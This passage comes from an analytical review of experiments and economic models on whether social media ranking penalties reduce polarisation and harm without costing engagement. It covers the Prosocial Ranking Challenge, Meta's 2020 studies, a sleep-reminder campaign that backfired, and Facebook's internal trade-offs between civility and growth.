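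- **Diverse Approval** replaced all posts about politics or social issues with ones that average Republicans and average Democrats would both find valuable. A language model guessed what each side would think, and the team did not systematically check its guesses.
- **Add News** removed nothing. It inserted stories from 95 reliable news outlets, matched to the topics in each user's feed, up to 15% of the posts a user saw in a day. A quarter came from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from the centre.

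Google's Jigsaw, which runs Perspective API, part-funded the two reordering arms. Jigsaw staff helped build the classifiers for both and co-authored the paper. The team says it chose these rankers because they were simple and researchers already widely used similar classifiers.

### A small fall in polarisation

Across all five rankers, the index fell by 0.027 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.003 to 0.05. The thermometer gap narrowed by 1.5 degrees, but taken on its own this result could be due to chance, since its interval runs from a fall of 3.0 to a rise of 0.1. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the US, so a fall of 1.5 degrees would undo two and a half years of growth. Roughly half of the narrowing came from people rating their own party less warmly, which not everyone would call an improvement.

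The team planned to pool the rankers before seeing any results, which protects against picking the best one afterwards. But it also planned ten primary outcomes, and the fall in polarisation would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing that many. Each ranker's separate estimate also showed a fall, which is mildly reassuring, but only those for Add News (0.044 SD) and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic (0.042 SD) were significant.

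The team found no effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence, and knowledge of the news, even among people who got extra news. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. An index of users' experiences, which covers things like whether they had learned something useful or seen something bad for the world, got worse by 0.038 SD. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of that decline.

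The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team expects larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranker. Its blog post, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, argues that the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, that less polarised people share less polarising material, and that journalists and politicians would adapt to the new ranking. The first point is hard to dispute, but the experiment couldn't test the other two because it changed only the participants' own feeds.

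### Was engagement sacrificed?

The table shows the published changes in daily desktop use. The averages are low because they include participants who rarely or never opened a given platform.

| Platform | Average minutes per day | Change in minutes (95% interval) | Change as a share of average use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 5.6 | −0.37 (−0.62 to −0.11) | −6.5% (−11% to −2%) |
| X | 3.0 | +0.32 (+0.17 to +0.47) | +11% (+6% to +16%) |
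| Reddit | 1.8 | −0.20 (−0.34 to −0.05) | −11% (−18% to −3%) |

A third of a minute is a loss of 6.5%, three times the size of LinkedIn's gain from its new ranking model. Stafford observes in *Another algorithm is possible* that engagement fell on two of the three platforms, despite the paper's headline.

Stray and colleagues estimate that total time across the three platforms changed by −0.19 minutes, with an interval from −0.40 to +0.03. The changes on the individual platforms add up to −0.24 minutes, although the two figures should match. Either figure amounts to a drop of about 2%. The total matters little to Meta, because it earns nothing when its users move to X.

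The usage figures also don't seem to describe all five rankers. On all three platforms, the pooled estimates are within 0.001 minutes of those for the two reordering rankers alone, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The cause is probably the statistical model, which compares usage on the same calendar day between people who enrolled on the same date and were the same number of days past the start of their treatment. For the control group, those days are counted from as early as September, when the reordering rankers started. The other three rankers started in October, so there were few control users to compare their users with. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit, which makes the gain on X less than half the pooled estimate.

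The separate estimates are more useful than an average across the five rankers, because a platform would adopt only one. The "±" figures are 95% margins of error.

| Ranker | Polarisation (SD) | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 ± 0.037 | −6% ± 6 | +5% ± 6 | −11% ± 13 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 ± 0.033 | −7% ± 4 | +16% ± 6 | −12% ± 7 |
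| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 ± 0.037 | −8% ± 3 | +12% ± 6 | −8% ± 9 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 ± 0.035 | +1% ± 3 | −17% ± 5 | +1% ± 5 |
| Add News | −0.044 ± 0.033 | −7% ± 3 | +6% ± 6 | −2% ± 7 |

On Facebook, both rankers that measurably reduced polarisation also reduced use. On X, the "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" ranker seems to have avoided this trade-off. It reduced polarisation and increased use without measurably worsening users' experiences.

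The team doesn't know why X differed. Stafford speculates that X had made its feed so infuriating that people found the alternatives a relief. That fits Epstein and colleagues' finding that X's feed was amplifying content that clashed with users' values in September and October 2024. It fits less well with the result for Diverse Approval, which filled the feed with posts meant to please both sides but cut time on X by a sixth.

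The changes on Facebook and X could also be due to chance differences between the groups before the rankers started. At that point, Facebook users in the treated groups spent 1.1 minutes a day more on the platform than those in the control group, and X users spent 0.9 minutes less. Because the analysis compares changes over time, it would show a fall on Facebook and a rise on X if those gaps closed on their own. This wouldn't explain the fall on Reddit, where the treated groups also started slightly lower. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the method gains precision from the large number of days, although much of the uncertainty comes from differences between people.

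The effect on revenue is unknown. The rankers left advertisements in place, but the team did not report how many advertisements people saw. In the browser-filter experiment, advertisement views on Facebook fell three times as much as time spent, so time alone is a poor guide to revenue. A count of posts viewed would have helped, but a software fault made Facebook's count unreliable.

The extension also couldn't alter or measure feeds on phones. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop, so much of their use could have gone unmeasured. If some people switched to the phone app, the losses are overstated. The sample was also 62% Democratic. Total time barely changed among Democrats but fell by 0.7 minutes a day among everyone else, a difference of borderline significance. A platform with more Republican users might therefore lose more usage.

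### Demoting partisan hostility on X

An earlier experiment, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), tested a narrower change. It used a browser extension to find political posts on X that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. These posts made up about 11% of what participants saw. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024. After a three-day baseline, the extension moved these posts far down some participants' feeds for seven days, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In a parallel experiment, it added more of them.

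People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group did (interval 0.2 to 4.1). People who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The effect reversed when the treatment did, which makes a chance result less likely. Demoting hostile posts also reduced anger and sadness while people were using the feed, but not in the survey afterwards.

Stray and colleagues' 1.5 degrees is the change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, while Piccardi and colleagues' figure covers only warmth towards the other party. The two are therefore not directly comparable, although Stray and colleagues describe them as similar. If about half of the 1.5 degrees came from people feeling less warm towards their own party, warmth towards the other party rose by less than one degree.

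Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement and conclude that any effect would be small, but their data don't really support that conclusion. People in the demotion group liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. Those rates are 16% and 38% lower. The differences could be due to chance in a group of 727 people, but a platform would care a great deal if they were real. Daily visits hardly differed (1.49 against 1.53), which is unsurprising because the team had told participants to use X every day.

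One finding is that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A platform might therefore lose little engagement by replacing hostile political posts with moderate ones, but it would probably lose more by demoting all political posts.

### Why did Meta's 2020 experiments find no change in attitudes?

During the 2020 US election, Meta and outside academics ran several experiments that switched people to chronological feeds, limited reshared posts, removed political advertisements, or showed less content from like-minded sources. None of these interventions changed affective polarisation.

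The last study is the closest to a ranking penalty. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 users for three months. For half of them, Facebook demoted all posts, political or not, from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. The share of like-minded content fell from 54% to 36%. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably.

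These results don't flatly contradict the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The difference is more likely to come from what the experiments changed than from a sample too small to detect the Challenge's effect. Nyhan and colleagues demoted like-minded sources, which mostly moved baby photos and posts from hobby groups, and reduced uncivil content only from 3.15% of views to 2.81%. Piccardi and colleagues almost eliminated the most hostile posts, whoever wrote them. Nyhan and colleagues say they can confidently rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more, and the Challenge's effect was less than a quarter of that. But they also calculate that their sample could detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.02 SD, so they would probably have noticed one of 0.03.

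Nyhan and colleagues' usage data are the best of any experiment in this section because they come from Facebook itself. Time spent fell by 0.02 SD, which could be due to chance. The number of posts people viewed fell significantly, from 267 a day to 255, or about 4%. Even this gentle change may therefore have lost Facebook some advertising revenue. People also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw, so a ranking model trained on clicks would tend to show more of them again.

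### What variety costs

Baumann, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Engagement-Diversity Tradeoffs in Social Media*, calculate what a platform loses by showing everyone a mix of content. Their model sorts tweets into $T$ types and requires every user to see at least an amount $\delta$ of each. With four types, $\delta=0.25$ means equal amounts of everything. They prove that the share of engagement lost is at most

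$$\min\left\{T\delta\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right),\ (T-1)\,\delta\right\}$$

where $\beta$ is the highest probability that any user retweets any type, and $\alpha$ is the lowest average probability for any user. If everyone is about equally keen on everything, $\alpha$ is close to $\beta$ and variety is nearly free. If each user cares about only one type, the loss can reach $(T-1)\delta$.

Baumann and colleagues then used tweets about abortion by 7,284 users in the summer of 2016 to estimate the loss. Giving up 5% of retweets gave a $\delta$ of about 0.03, which is 12% of the way to an equal mix, though in the worst case reaching that level would lose 9%. Giving up 10% gave about 0.07. Those are large losses for modest variety, but the users in the model never leave, and retweets are a crude stand-in for revenue. Baumann and colleagues also cite a field experiment at Spotify, in which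 personalised podcast recommendations raised engagement and made people's listening less diverse.

The loss may be smaller if the algorithm chooses which unfamiliar posts to show. In the field experiment reported in *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025), an algorithm showed people less novel content than their peers shared with them, but people engaged with more of it. A few well-matched unfamiliar posts could therefore have more effect than many random ones. Add News used this approach, but people still spent less time on Facebook.

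Users may also prefer the feed that misleads them. In a 2026 experiment described in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts. Another 1,000 then gave their views on six topics before and after reading a feed of three posts. One algorithm picked posts that the reader's own political side had approved of, much as personalised engagement ranking does. It produced the most polarised and least accurate beliefs of the five tested, yet readers rated its posts as more insightful. A bridging algorithm increased agreement on some topics, and an "intelligence" algorithm, which picked posts expected to improve the accuracy of the group's judgements, did make them more accurate.

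Three posts are too few to show whether users would return the next day. But the ratings suggest that firms may not find better feeds by asking users what they like, because satisfaction surveys would have favoured the worst algorithm.

### Is it cheaper to replace a post than to hide it?

Reordering a feed could plausibly reduce polarisation without losing usage. When a filter hides a post, the next one moves up, and the user sooner reaches the less appealing posts at the end of the queue. A replacement from outside the queue keeps the feed as long as before and may be nearly as appealing. Demoting a post also lets people who badly want to read an argument scroll down to it.

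This remains a hypothesis because none of these experiments randomly assigned the same posts to be hidden, demoted or replaced. Hiding toxic posts cut time on Facebook by 9%, while Challenging Stereotypes, which replaced posts, cut it by 8%, and Add News cut it by 7%. Comparing these results doesn't settle the question, because the margins of error overlap and the experiments took place two years apart with different participants.

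The reordering rankers offer a better hint. They moved most of the first batch of posts and reduced time on Facebook about as much as a filter that hid only one post in fifteen. Moving a post therefore seems to reduce usage far less than hiding one, though moving a post a few places is also a much smaller change. Some members of the Challenge team are now building open-source recommenders for Bluesky, a smaller social network, where they could run the missing comparison on live feeds, including on phones.

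## Why do some harm-reducing changes fail or backfire?

Most of the field experiments on hiding or reordering posts changed what a small group of people saw, while the rest of the platform stayed the same. Users' tastes, the ranking model and the supply of posts can all shift when a platform changes its own ranking. These shifts can cancel or even reverse the benefit.

### When users find the harm elsewhere

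In the model by Chee and colleagues, users meet harmful items only when they reject the platform's recommendations and look elsewhere. If tastes are fixed, the chance that such a search ends in harm, $r$, is the same whatever the platform recommends, so a harm penalty changes nothing.

Chee and colleagues then let tastes drift towards what people consume. They describe each item and each user's taste as a list of numbers, and an item appeals more when the two lists match better. After each choice, the user's taste moves on average to

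$$u_{t+1}=\beta u_0+\alpha v_t+(1-\alpha-\beta)\,u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the current taste, $v_t$ is the chosen item and $u_0$ is the taste the person started with. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly the item and the original taste pull. Chee and colleagues judge a feed by its clicks and harm once tastes have settled. Recommendations now affect $r$, because someone who keeps watching items that resemble harmful ones is more likely to pick a harmful one when searching elsewhere.

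Suppose a platform can recommend one of two fitness videos. Video A is about strict dieting and resembles material on websites that promote dangerous diets, and video B is about strength training. Users click on A 81% of the time and B 80% of the time, and these rates stay fixed for simplicity. At first, 10% of searches outside the platform end in harm. Once tastes have settled, that share is 50% if the platform recommends A and 1% if it recommends B. The platform's objective is the chance of a click minus $\lambda$ times the chance of harm. These invented numbers give it the following values.

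| Harm weight | A, original tastes | B, original tastes | A, settled tastes | B, settled tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 10 | 0.62 | 0.60 | −0.14 | 0.78 |
| λ = 100 | −1.09 | −1.20 | −8.69 | 0.60 |

A common method for problems like this alternates between finding the best recommendation for current tastes and working out where tastes would settle under it. Here, the first step always picks A, even after the second step moves tastes towards dieting, because the more clickable video wins for any fixed taste. The method never takes the harm weight into account, so the shortfall grows from 0.92 at $\lambda=10$ to 9.29 at $\lambda=100$ and has no upper limit. Chee and colleagues prove the general result with a similar example, in which two harmless items are almost equally appealing but only one resembles the harmful item.

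The proposed alternative is a gradient method. It calculates how a small change in the recommendations would alter the tastes people end up with, includes that effect in the objective, and keeps making small improvements. It might still miss the best possible feed, because the problem can have several local peaks.

They tested the methods on film data, using the 100 most-rated films in each of five genres and the estimated tastes of 100 users per genre. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" in any of five categories, including violence and profanity. The table shows what percentage of choices were clicks on a recommendation, and what percentage were harmful, once tastes had settled. Ordinary ranking recommends the best match for a user's original taste.

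| Genre | Clicks: ordinary | Clicks: alternating | Clicks: gradient | Harm: ordinary | Harm: alternating | Harm: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 77.8 | 77.4 | 81.0 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Adventure | 64.5 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Comedy | 64.5 | 68.4 | 71.7 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Fantasy | 60.3 | 66.2 | 64.9 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Sci-Fi | 74.9 | 74.2 | 81.2 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

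The gradient method raised clicks and reduced harm in all five genres compared with ordinary ranking. Chee and colleagues report an improvement of up to 77% in the combined objective, but that figure is relative to recommending science fiction films at random. Harm in that genre was about a third lower than under ordinary ranking. The alternating method did about as well as ordinary ranking or better, so the severe failure that the theorem allows did not occur in this data.

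Nobody watched any of these recommendations, so the drift in tastes comes only from the formula. The main tests also assume that a harmless film shifts tastes twice as strongly as a harmful one. When Chee and colleagues strengthened the effect of harmful films, the gradient method's advantage shrank. The method also works by steering what people like, which some of the researchers they cite regard as manipulation. But if the model is right, ordinary ranking changes tastes too, so a platform can't avoid the problem by ignoring its effect on tastes.

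### A sleep reminder that kept people up

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe a real campaign that backfired. It ran on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m. from 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores for a random 10% of its users. The boost ended for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed, so it affected at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user gets in a day.

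Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 who got no boost. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group and total use was 2.18% higher. In a separate week-by-week analysis, they found that the difference lasted long after the boost ended.

| Week | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
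| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 6 weeks later | +4.8% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | +0.4% (could be chance) |

Only 18.5% of the boosted group saw a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the other group. If the whole effect came from people who saw a reminder because of the boost, their late-night use nearly doubled, a surprisingly large response to one short video. The late-night increase is much too large to be chance. The later gains in total use are less certain and only borderline significant in some weeks.

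The reminder may have worked as intended on a few people. Among users who had not opened the app late at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the boosted group, though this difference is also borderline.

The failed campaign was a commercial success for the platform, raising total use by about as much as LinkedIn's new ranking model raised time spent. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could run such campaigns deliberately to learn what users like, though they acknowledge that this conflicts with the aim of improving well-being. They did not measure sleep or well-being, so the harm from the extra late-night viewing is unknown.

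### Did the algorithm learn something?

Luo and colleagues think the campaign corrected the ranking system's underestimate of users' interest in celebrity videos. A system that rarely shows someone these videos gets little evidence about whether that person likes them, so a wrong estimate can last a long time. The boost produced new evidence, which the system used to choose later videos.

In their model, $\theta$ is the share of such videos that would suit the user best and $m$ is the system's estimate of it. New data moves the estimate a fraction $\omega$ of the way towards the truth, and the platform changes the feed only if

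$$\omega\,|\theta-m|>\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest shift worth acting on. Suppose the ideal share is 50%, the estimate is 20% and $\Delta$ is 10 percentage points. Ordinary data with $\omega=0.2$ would move the estimate by 6 points, so the feed would stay the same. The richer data from a boost, with $\omega=0.6$, would move it by 18 points, and the share would rise to 38%. The threshold is a simplification, and Luo and colleagues don't claim that the platform uses one like it.

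The best evidence for this explanation is that the mix of recommended videos changed and did not revert. Categories that celebrity-video viewers also liked gained a larger share of the feed, while farming, cars and books lost some. If the reminders had simply been novel or persuasive, their effect should have faded once the boost ended.

The evidence counts against a more serious rival explanation, that the reminders worked as advertisements for celebrity content. If they had, people should have become more eager to watch the celebrity-related videos they were offered. People watched a larger proportion of the videos recommended to them, but the increase covered almost all categories and had no measurable link to how closely a category was related to celebrities. Luo and colleagues attribute it to better choices of videos within each category. People also didn't seem to like the app more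 in general, because their viewing of live streams, which the boosted ranking system doesn't select, didn't change.

These tests make advertising a less likely explanation for the extra use, but they don't establish that the algorithm's learning caused it. Celebrity entertainment made up 2.03% of recommended videos before the campaign, and its share rose by only about 0.03 percentage points during the campaign and 0.01 points afterwards. For someone shown 400 videos a day, the later change is one extra celebrity video every three weeks. If the change happened entirely among people who saw a reminder because of the boost, it would be about six times larger for them, or one extra video every three or four days. Games gained much more than celebrity videos, so if the algorithm detected an unmet taste, it was mostly for other kinds of video.

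The extra late-night use could also have caused the change in the mix, rather than the other way around. If people watch more games and anime at 2 a.m. than at noon, anyone who stays up later will have more of both in their daily total, even if the algorithm has learned nothing new. Luo and colleagues analyse the mix by day, not by hour, so their results can't rule this out.

Habit is another possible explanation. Luo and colleagues reject it because a habit should repeat old viewing patterns and not change the mix of videos. But staying up late can itself become a habit, and that could change the mix in the way just described. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still clearly higher but total use was not, which is consistent with people moving some of their viewing to later hours.

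In a further test of the learning explanation, Luo and colleagues expected the share of celebrity videos to rise most among users who had previously seen a moderate number, because the system would have the most left to learn about them. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a well-meant ranking change can backfire, but weaker evidence about the cause.

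It is also unclear whether a harm penalty would backfire in this way, since a penalty takes posts away from people and the campaign added one. A penalty could still distort what the model learns, because the people who scroll far enough to reach a demoted post are probably the ones who like such posts most. If the model trains on their clicks without adjusting for the demotion, it will overestimate how much everyone else would like the post. Suppose a post has a value of 10 and a penalty of 4, so its score is 6. If clicks from keen users raise its estimated value to 12, its score rises to 8, which cancels half of the penalty. Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook experiment gives some reason to expect this, because people became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw.

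### What ranking teaches people to post

Ranking also affects what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which messages will spread, and that this gradually changes the information available to everyone. The treatment and control groups in an experiment would then both see posts written for the ranked feed, which could help explain why some experiments find that changing people's feeds has little effect on their attitudes, even if ranking does serious damage. Clementson's article is a commentary, though, and doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

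Chen, Li and Preuss model this relationship between exposure and effort in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026). In their model, creators want attention and work harder when they get more of it. Viewers gain from good content in the category they like, but every post and advertisement takes up some of their attention. The platform turns viewers' gains into revenue by showing them as many advertisements as they will put up with.

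In this model, the platform sometimes shows people posts that aren't worth their time. Suppose a creator has 100 fans, and each extra viewer leads the creator to improve the post by an amount worth 0.01 to each fan. Showing the post to someone with no interest in it wastes attention worth 0.5, but the fans gain 1 in total. The platform benefits as long as the uninterested viewer gets enough from the rest of the feed to stay.

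If the platform stopped showing the post to uninterested viewers, an ordinary test would overstate the benefit. The viewers in the test group would each gain 0.5, but the creator would put in less effort, and the test would miss the fall in quality because it would affect the test and comparison groups alike. A test can also understate the benefit of a harm penalty, because if the penalty discourages people from writing abusive posts, both groups benefit.

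The model also predicts what Chen and colleagues call an "attention cliff", where the platform gives no attention to creators below a certain level of ability but a substantial amount to those just above it. Near the cliff, a modest penalty could end a creator's exposure. That would be useful against someone who posts abuse, but a serious mistake if a classifier had misread harmless posts. Creators in niche categories are at particular risk because their audiences are small and only the most able are worth promoting. In some cases the whole category disappears.

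A platform can also pay creators instead of giving them more exposure. Under fairly mild conditions, the most profitable arrangement in the model rewards less able creators with exposure alone and the most able with both exposure and payments. As advertising becomes more lucrative, the platform relies more on payments and shows fewer posts to people who don't want them. A firm that demotes some kinds of content could pay for alternatives. But the part of the model described here doesn't include harmful content, so these implications for harm penalties are untested.

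LinkedIn has measured how creators respond to ranking in a real feed. Tu, Lo and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback Shaping*, describe a score that includes the author's interests as well as the viewer's:

$$\text{score}=a\times(\text{value to viewer})+(1-a)\times p_{\text{feedback}}\times C$$

Here $p_{\text{feedback}}$ is the chance that the viewer will like, comment on or share the post, $C$ represents how strongly more feedback would encourage the author to post again, and $a$ sets the balance between the two sides. The first version set $C=e^{-F}$, where $F$ is the amount of feedback the author can already expect. $C$ is 1 for an author who expects no feedback and about 0.05 for one who expects three responses. The feed therefore gave extra weight to posts by authors who were getting little feedback.

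To measure the effect on creators, LinkedIn randomly split a sample of members into two groups, changed the feeds of those members' connections, and tracked what the members themselves did. The first version raised the number of creators who posted again the following week by 5.3%, although LinkedIn had tuned it to leave measures of viewers' behaviour unchanged. A later version, which used a statistical model to estimate each author's $C$, added another 3.5%, but that gain could be due to chance. The later version's measured gains among viewers were all below 0.5%.

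An ordinary test on viewers would therefore have found almost no effect from a change that kept noticeably more people posting. The results are old and cover how many people post, not what they write. Rewarding people for posting again also encourages spammers, if they respond to feedback. Still, Tu and colleagues show that a platform can change creators' behaviour through ranking and measure the result, so a similar experiment could test whether a harm penalty leads people to write fewer hostile posts.

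### How to catch a backfire

The platform measured late-night use, the behaviour it wanted to reduce, so it could see that the sleep campaign had failed. If it had measured only whether the reminders reached people, the campaign would have looked successful, since the boosted group was eight times as likely to see one. Similarly, a firm that demotes abusive posts should check how much abuse people still see and write, as well as how many posts it demoted.

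It was clear after one week that the campaign had backfired, but measuring how long the effect lasted took two months of data. Changes that work by shifting users' tastes or what creators post may need long tests before any effect appears, because a creator, for example, has to notice that hostile posts are getting less attention, try something else and see whether it does better.

To keep an intervention from distorting what a ranking model learns, engineers can record which views the intervention caused and leave them out of the training data. For the sleep campaign, leaving out only the reminders would not be enough, because the campaign also caused people's extra late-night viewing. But leaving out too much would give the model less data on what those users like.

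A platform could test whether this precaution is necessary by showing the boosted videos to two random groups and training on the resulting data from only one. If late-night use stayed equally high in both groups, the algorithm's learning would not be the cause, and changing the training data would not fix the problem. Luo and colleagues' experiment had no such comparison. The ranking model also learns from all users together, so the campaign may have slightly changed the feeds of people who got no boost, which would make the measured effects too small.

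Effects on creators are the hardest to test. LinkedIn's method needs groups of connected users, and it detects only fairly large effects because there are far fewer groups than individual users. The groups also overlap, which makes effects look smaller than they are. On Facebook and Instagram, where most content now comes from accounts that users don't follow, changing the feeds of a creator's connections would affect only a small part of the creator's audience. A platform could instead introduce a penalty in only some countries or languages. But there are few countries or languages to compare, and they differ in many other ways, so the test would detect only a large change in what people post.

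## Would firms adopt these constraints unprompted, and what does law add?

A firm that ran all of these tests would know what a harm penalty costs it. Whether it would adopt the penalty depends on how much of the benefit reaches the firm and what happens if it does nothing.

### When harm pays

In the theory of harmful yet engaging content by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, a user chooses how much time $q$ to spend on a platform to get as much as possible from

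$$u(q,h)-w(1+a)\,q$$

Here $u$ is the benefit the user gets from the platform, $h$ is the harmful share of the feed, $w$ is the value of the user's time, and $a$ is the amount of advertising, which takes users' time as a price would take their money. Harmful content lowers $u$ overall, but it can make each extra minute more tempting.

For an invented example, suppose the whole expression equals $(2+h)\,q-\tfrac12 q^2-4h$. The user's best choice is then $q=2+h$ hours.

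| Harmful share of the feed | Hours the user chooses | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

The user stays because the net benefit is still positive, and an ad-funded platform has 50% more time to show ads. A subscription platform can charge at most the net benefit, so the same content cuts its maximum price by three quarters.

An advertising platform also has reasons to limit harmful content. Some users would leave because their net benefit would fall below zero, and advertisers may pay less per view. The platform shows harmful content only as long as the gain from users' extra time outweighs these losses.

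Subscriptions don't always solve the problem either. If users value a platform more when others are active on it, harmful content that makes everyone more active can raise what each user would pay. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues show in an online appendix that a subscription platform may then display harmful content too.

News sites provide some evidence for the basic prediction. Yan and Miller (2025), in *Engagement vs. Commitment*, found that more exposure to polarising content led people to spend more time on a site but made them less likely to subscribe. The effect on subscriptions was strongest when political interest was intense.

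All of this concerns harm to the platform's own users. Harm to anyone else affects the firm's profit only if someone makes it matter.

### Why firms limit harm anyway

The theory suggests that platforms have some incentive to carry harmful content but would not let everything through. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, told Congress in July 2020 that Facebook had no incentive to carry harmful content because people don't like it, as quoted in The Markup's *Facebook Had an Anxiety-Producing 2020* (2020). Rafael Jiménez-Durán, one of the economists behind the theory, points out in an article for Bocconi University that SixDegrees.com, an early social network, had terms of service much like today's in 1998, long before advertisers boycotted platforms or regulators fined them.

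One possible explanation, from the appendix to the theory, is that a platform can profit from showing some harmful posts and visibly removing others if users like to see it punish rule-breakers. Jiménez-Durán leaves this for future research to confirm. Fines seem to have been a weak motive at first. German fines on Facebook for failing to remove hateful content were infrequent and had reached at most €2 million when the appendix was written.

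Cunningham lists motives for moderation besides retention. Decision-makers often feel a moral duty not to amplify harmful content, and such content also causes friction with advertisers, app stores, regulators, journalists, investors and employees. By Cunningham's rough figures, a firm with revenue of $100 billion and costs of $60 billion would spend 5% of its costs, or $3 billion a year, on moderation, while the 0.1% effect on retention would be worth about $100 million, too little to explain the spending on its own. However, the 0.1% comes from adjusting feeds that firms already moderate, and a platform with no moderation might lose far more.

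Outside pressure can change a firm's priorities quickly. Fortune (2024) describes a complaint by the state of New Mexico, which alleges that Meta knew adults were soliciting minors on its platform and treated this as urgent only "when it had to". The pressure in that case came from the App Store. But such pressure doesn't necessarily match the harm. *How Meta and TikTok turn user rage into revenue* (Lapienyte, 2026) describes a BBC investigation based on a dozen whistleblowers and insiders. The investigation reported that TikTok prioritised some complaints involving politicians to avoid regulation or bans, and that Meta told engineers to allow more borderline content to compete with TikTok. The companies denied wrongdoing.

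Firms also avoid appearing to judge content. In 2020, Facebook told News Feed engineers not to use words such as "trust", "quality" and "authority", and to talk about user preferences instead. Cunningham says platforms often demote posts because they spread in a pattern associated with hate or misinformation, though using that pattern to help a classifier find the harmful posts would be more efficient. The indirect penalty is easier to defend politically, but it also demotes harmless posts that spread in the same way.

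### What Facebook did when the aims clashed

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) draws on internal documents to describe experiments in which Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to call a post bad for the world if it had reached many people. A team then trained a model to predict these answers and demoted the posts the model rated worst.

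The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. The team wrote that the results were good apart from this fall in "sessions", which executives watched closely. The team then tried demoting more posts, each less strongly. This left more objectionable content in the feed, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

In effect, Facebook lowered the harm weight until it could no longer detect a loss of usage. The case shows that a firm will adopt a penalty that doesn't appear to reduce usage, and that such a penalty could reduce some harm. It also suggests that Facebook didn't reduce harm further because doing so would have reduced usage. Roose and colleagues don't report how far sessions fell or how much objectionable content the final version removed, so we can't tell how much usage Facebook would have given up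 by keeping the stronger version. A Facebook spokesman replied that the company never makes a feed change solely because of its effect on time spent.

After the November 2020 election, Facebook also temporarily gave more weight to its quality scores for news publishers, which made large mainstream outlets more visible and hyperpartisan pages less visible. Some employees pressed the company to keep the "nicer news feed", but the executive in charge of integrity said Facebook had never planned to make the change permanent. In an internal survey that month, about half of employees thought Facebook had a positive impact on the world, down from roughly three quarters earlier in the year.

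There were obstacles besides usage. Facebook built a classifier for "hate bait", posts that stay within the rules but attract many hateful comments, and applied it to groups but not to pages. According to two people familiar with the discussions, the policy team had found that a wider version would mainly affect right-wing publishers. The integrity executive disputed this, saying a wider version could punish publishers for other people's comments and let opponents sabotage a page by posting toxic ones.

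A second dispute concerned Facebook's 2018 switch to favouring "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that Facebook's internal points system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction and 30 for a significant comment. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and daily user numbers mostly improved. Publishers and political parties adapted to the new weights. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative.

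Facebook's data scientists focused on "downstream MSI", a term that ranked a post higher if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that weakening this term for civic and health information reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When the integrity team proposed a broader change that April, Zuckerberg was open to testing it. But the team leader wrote in notes of the meeting, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

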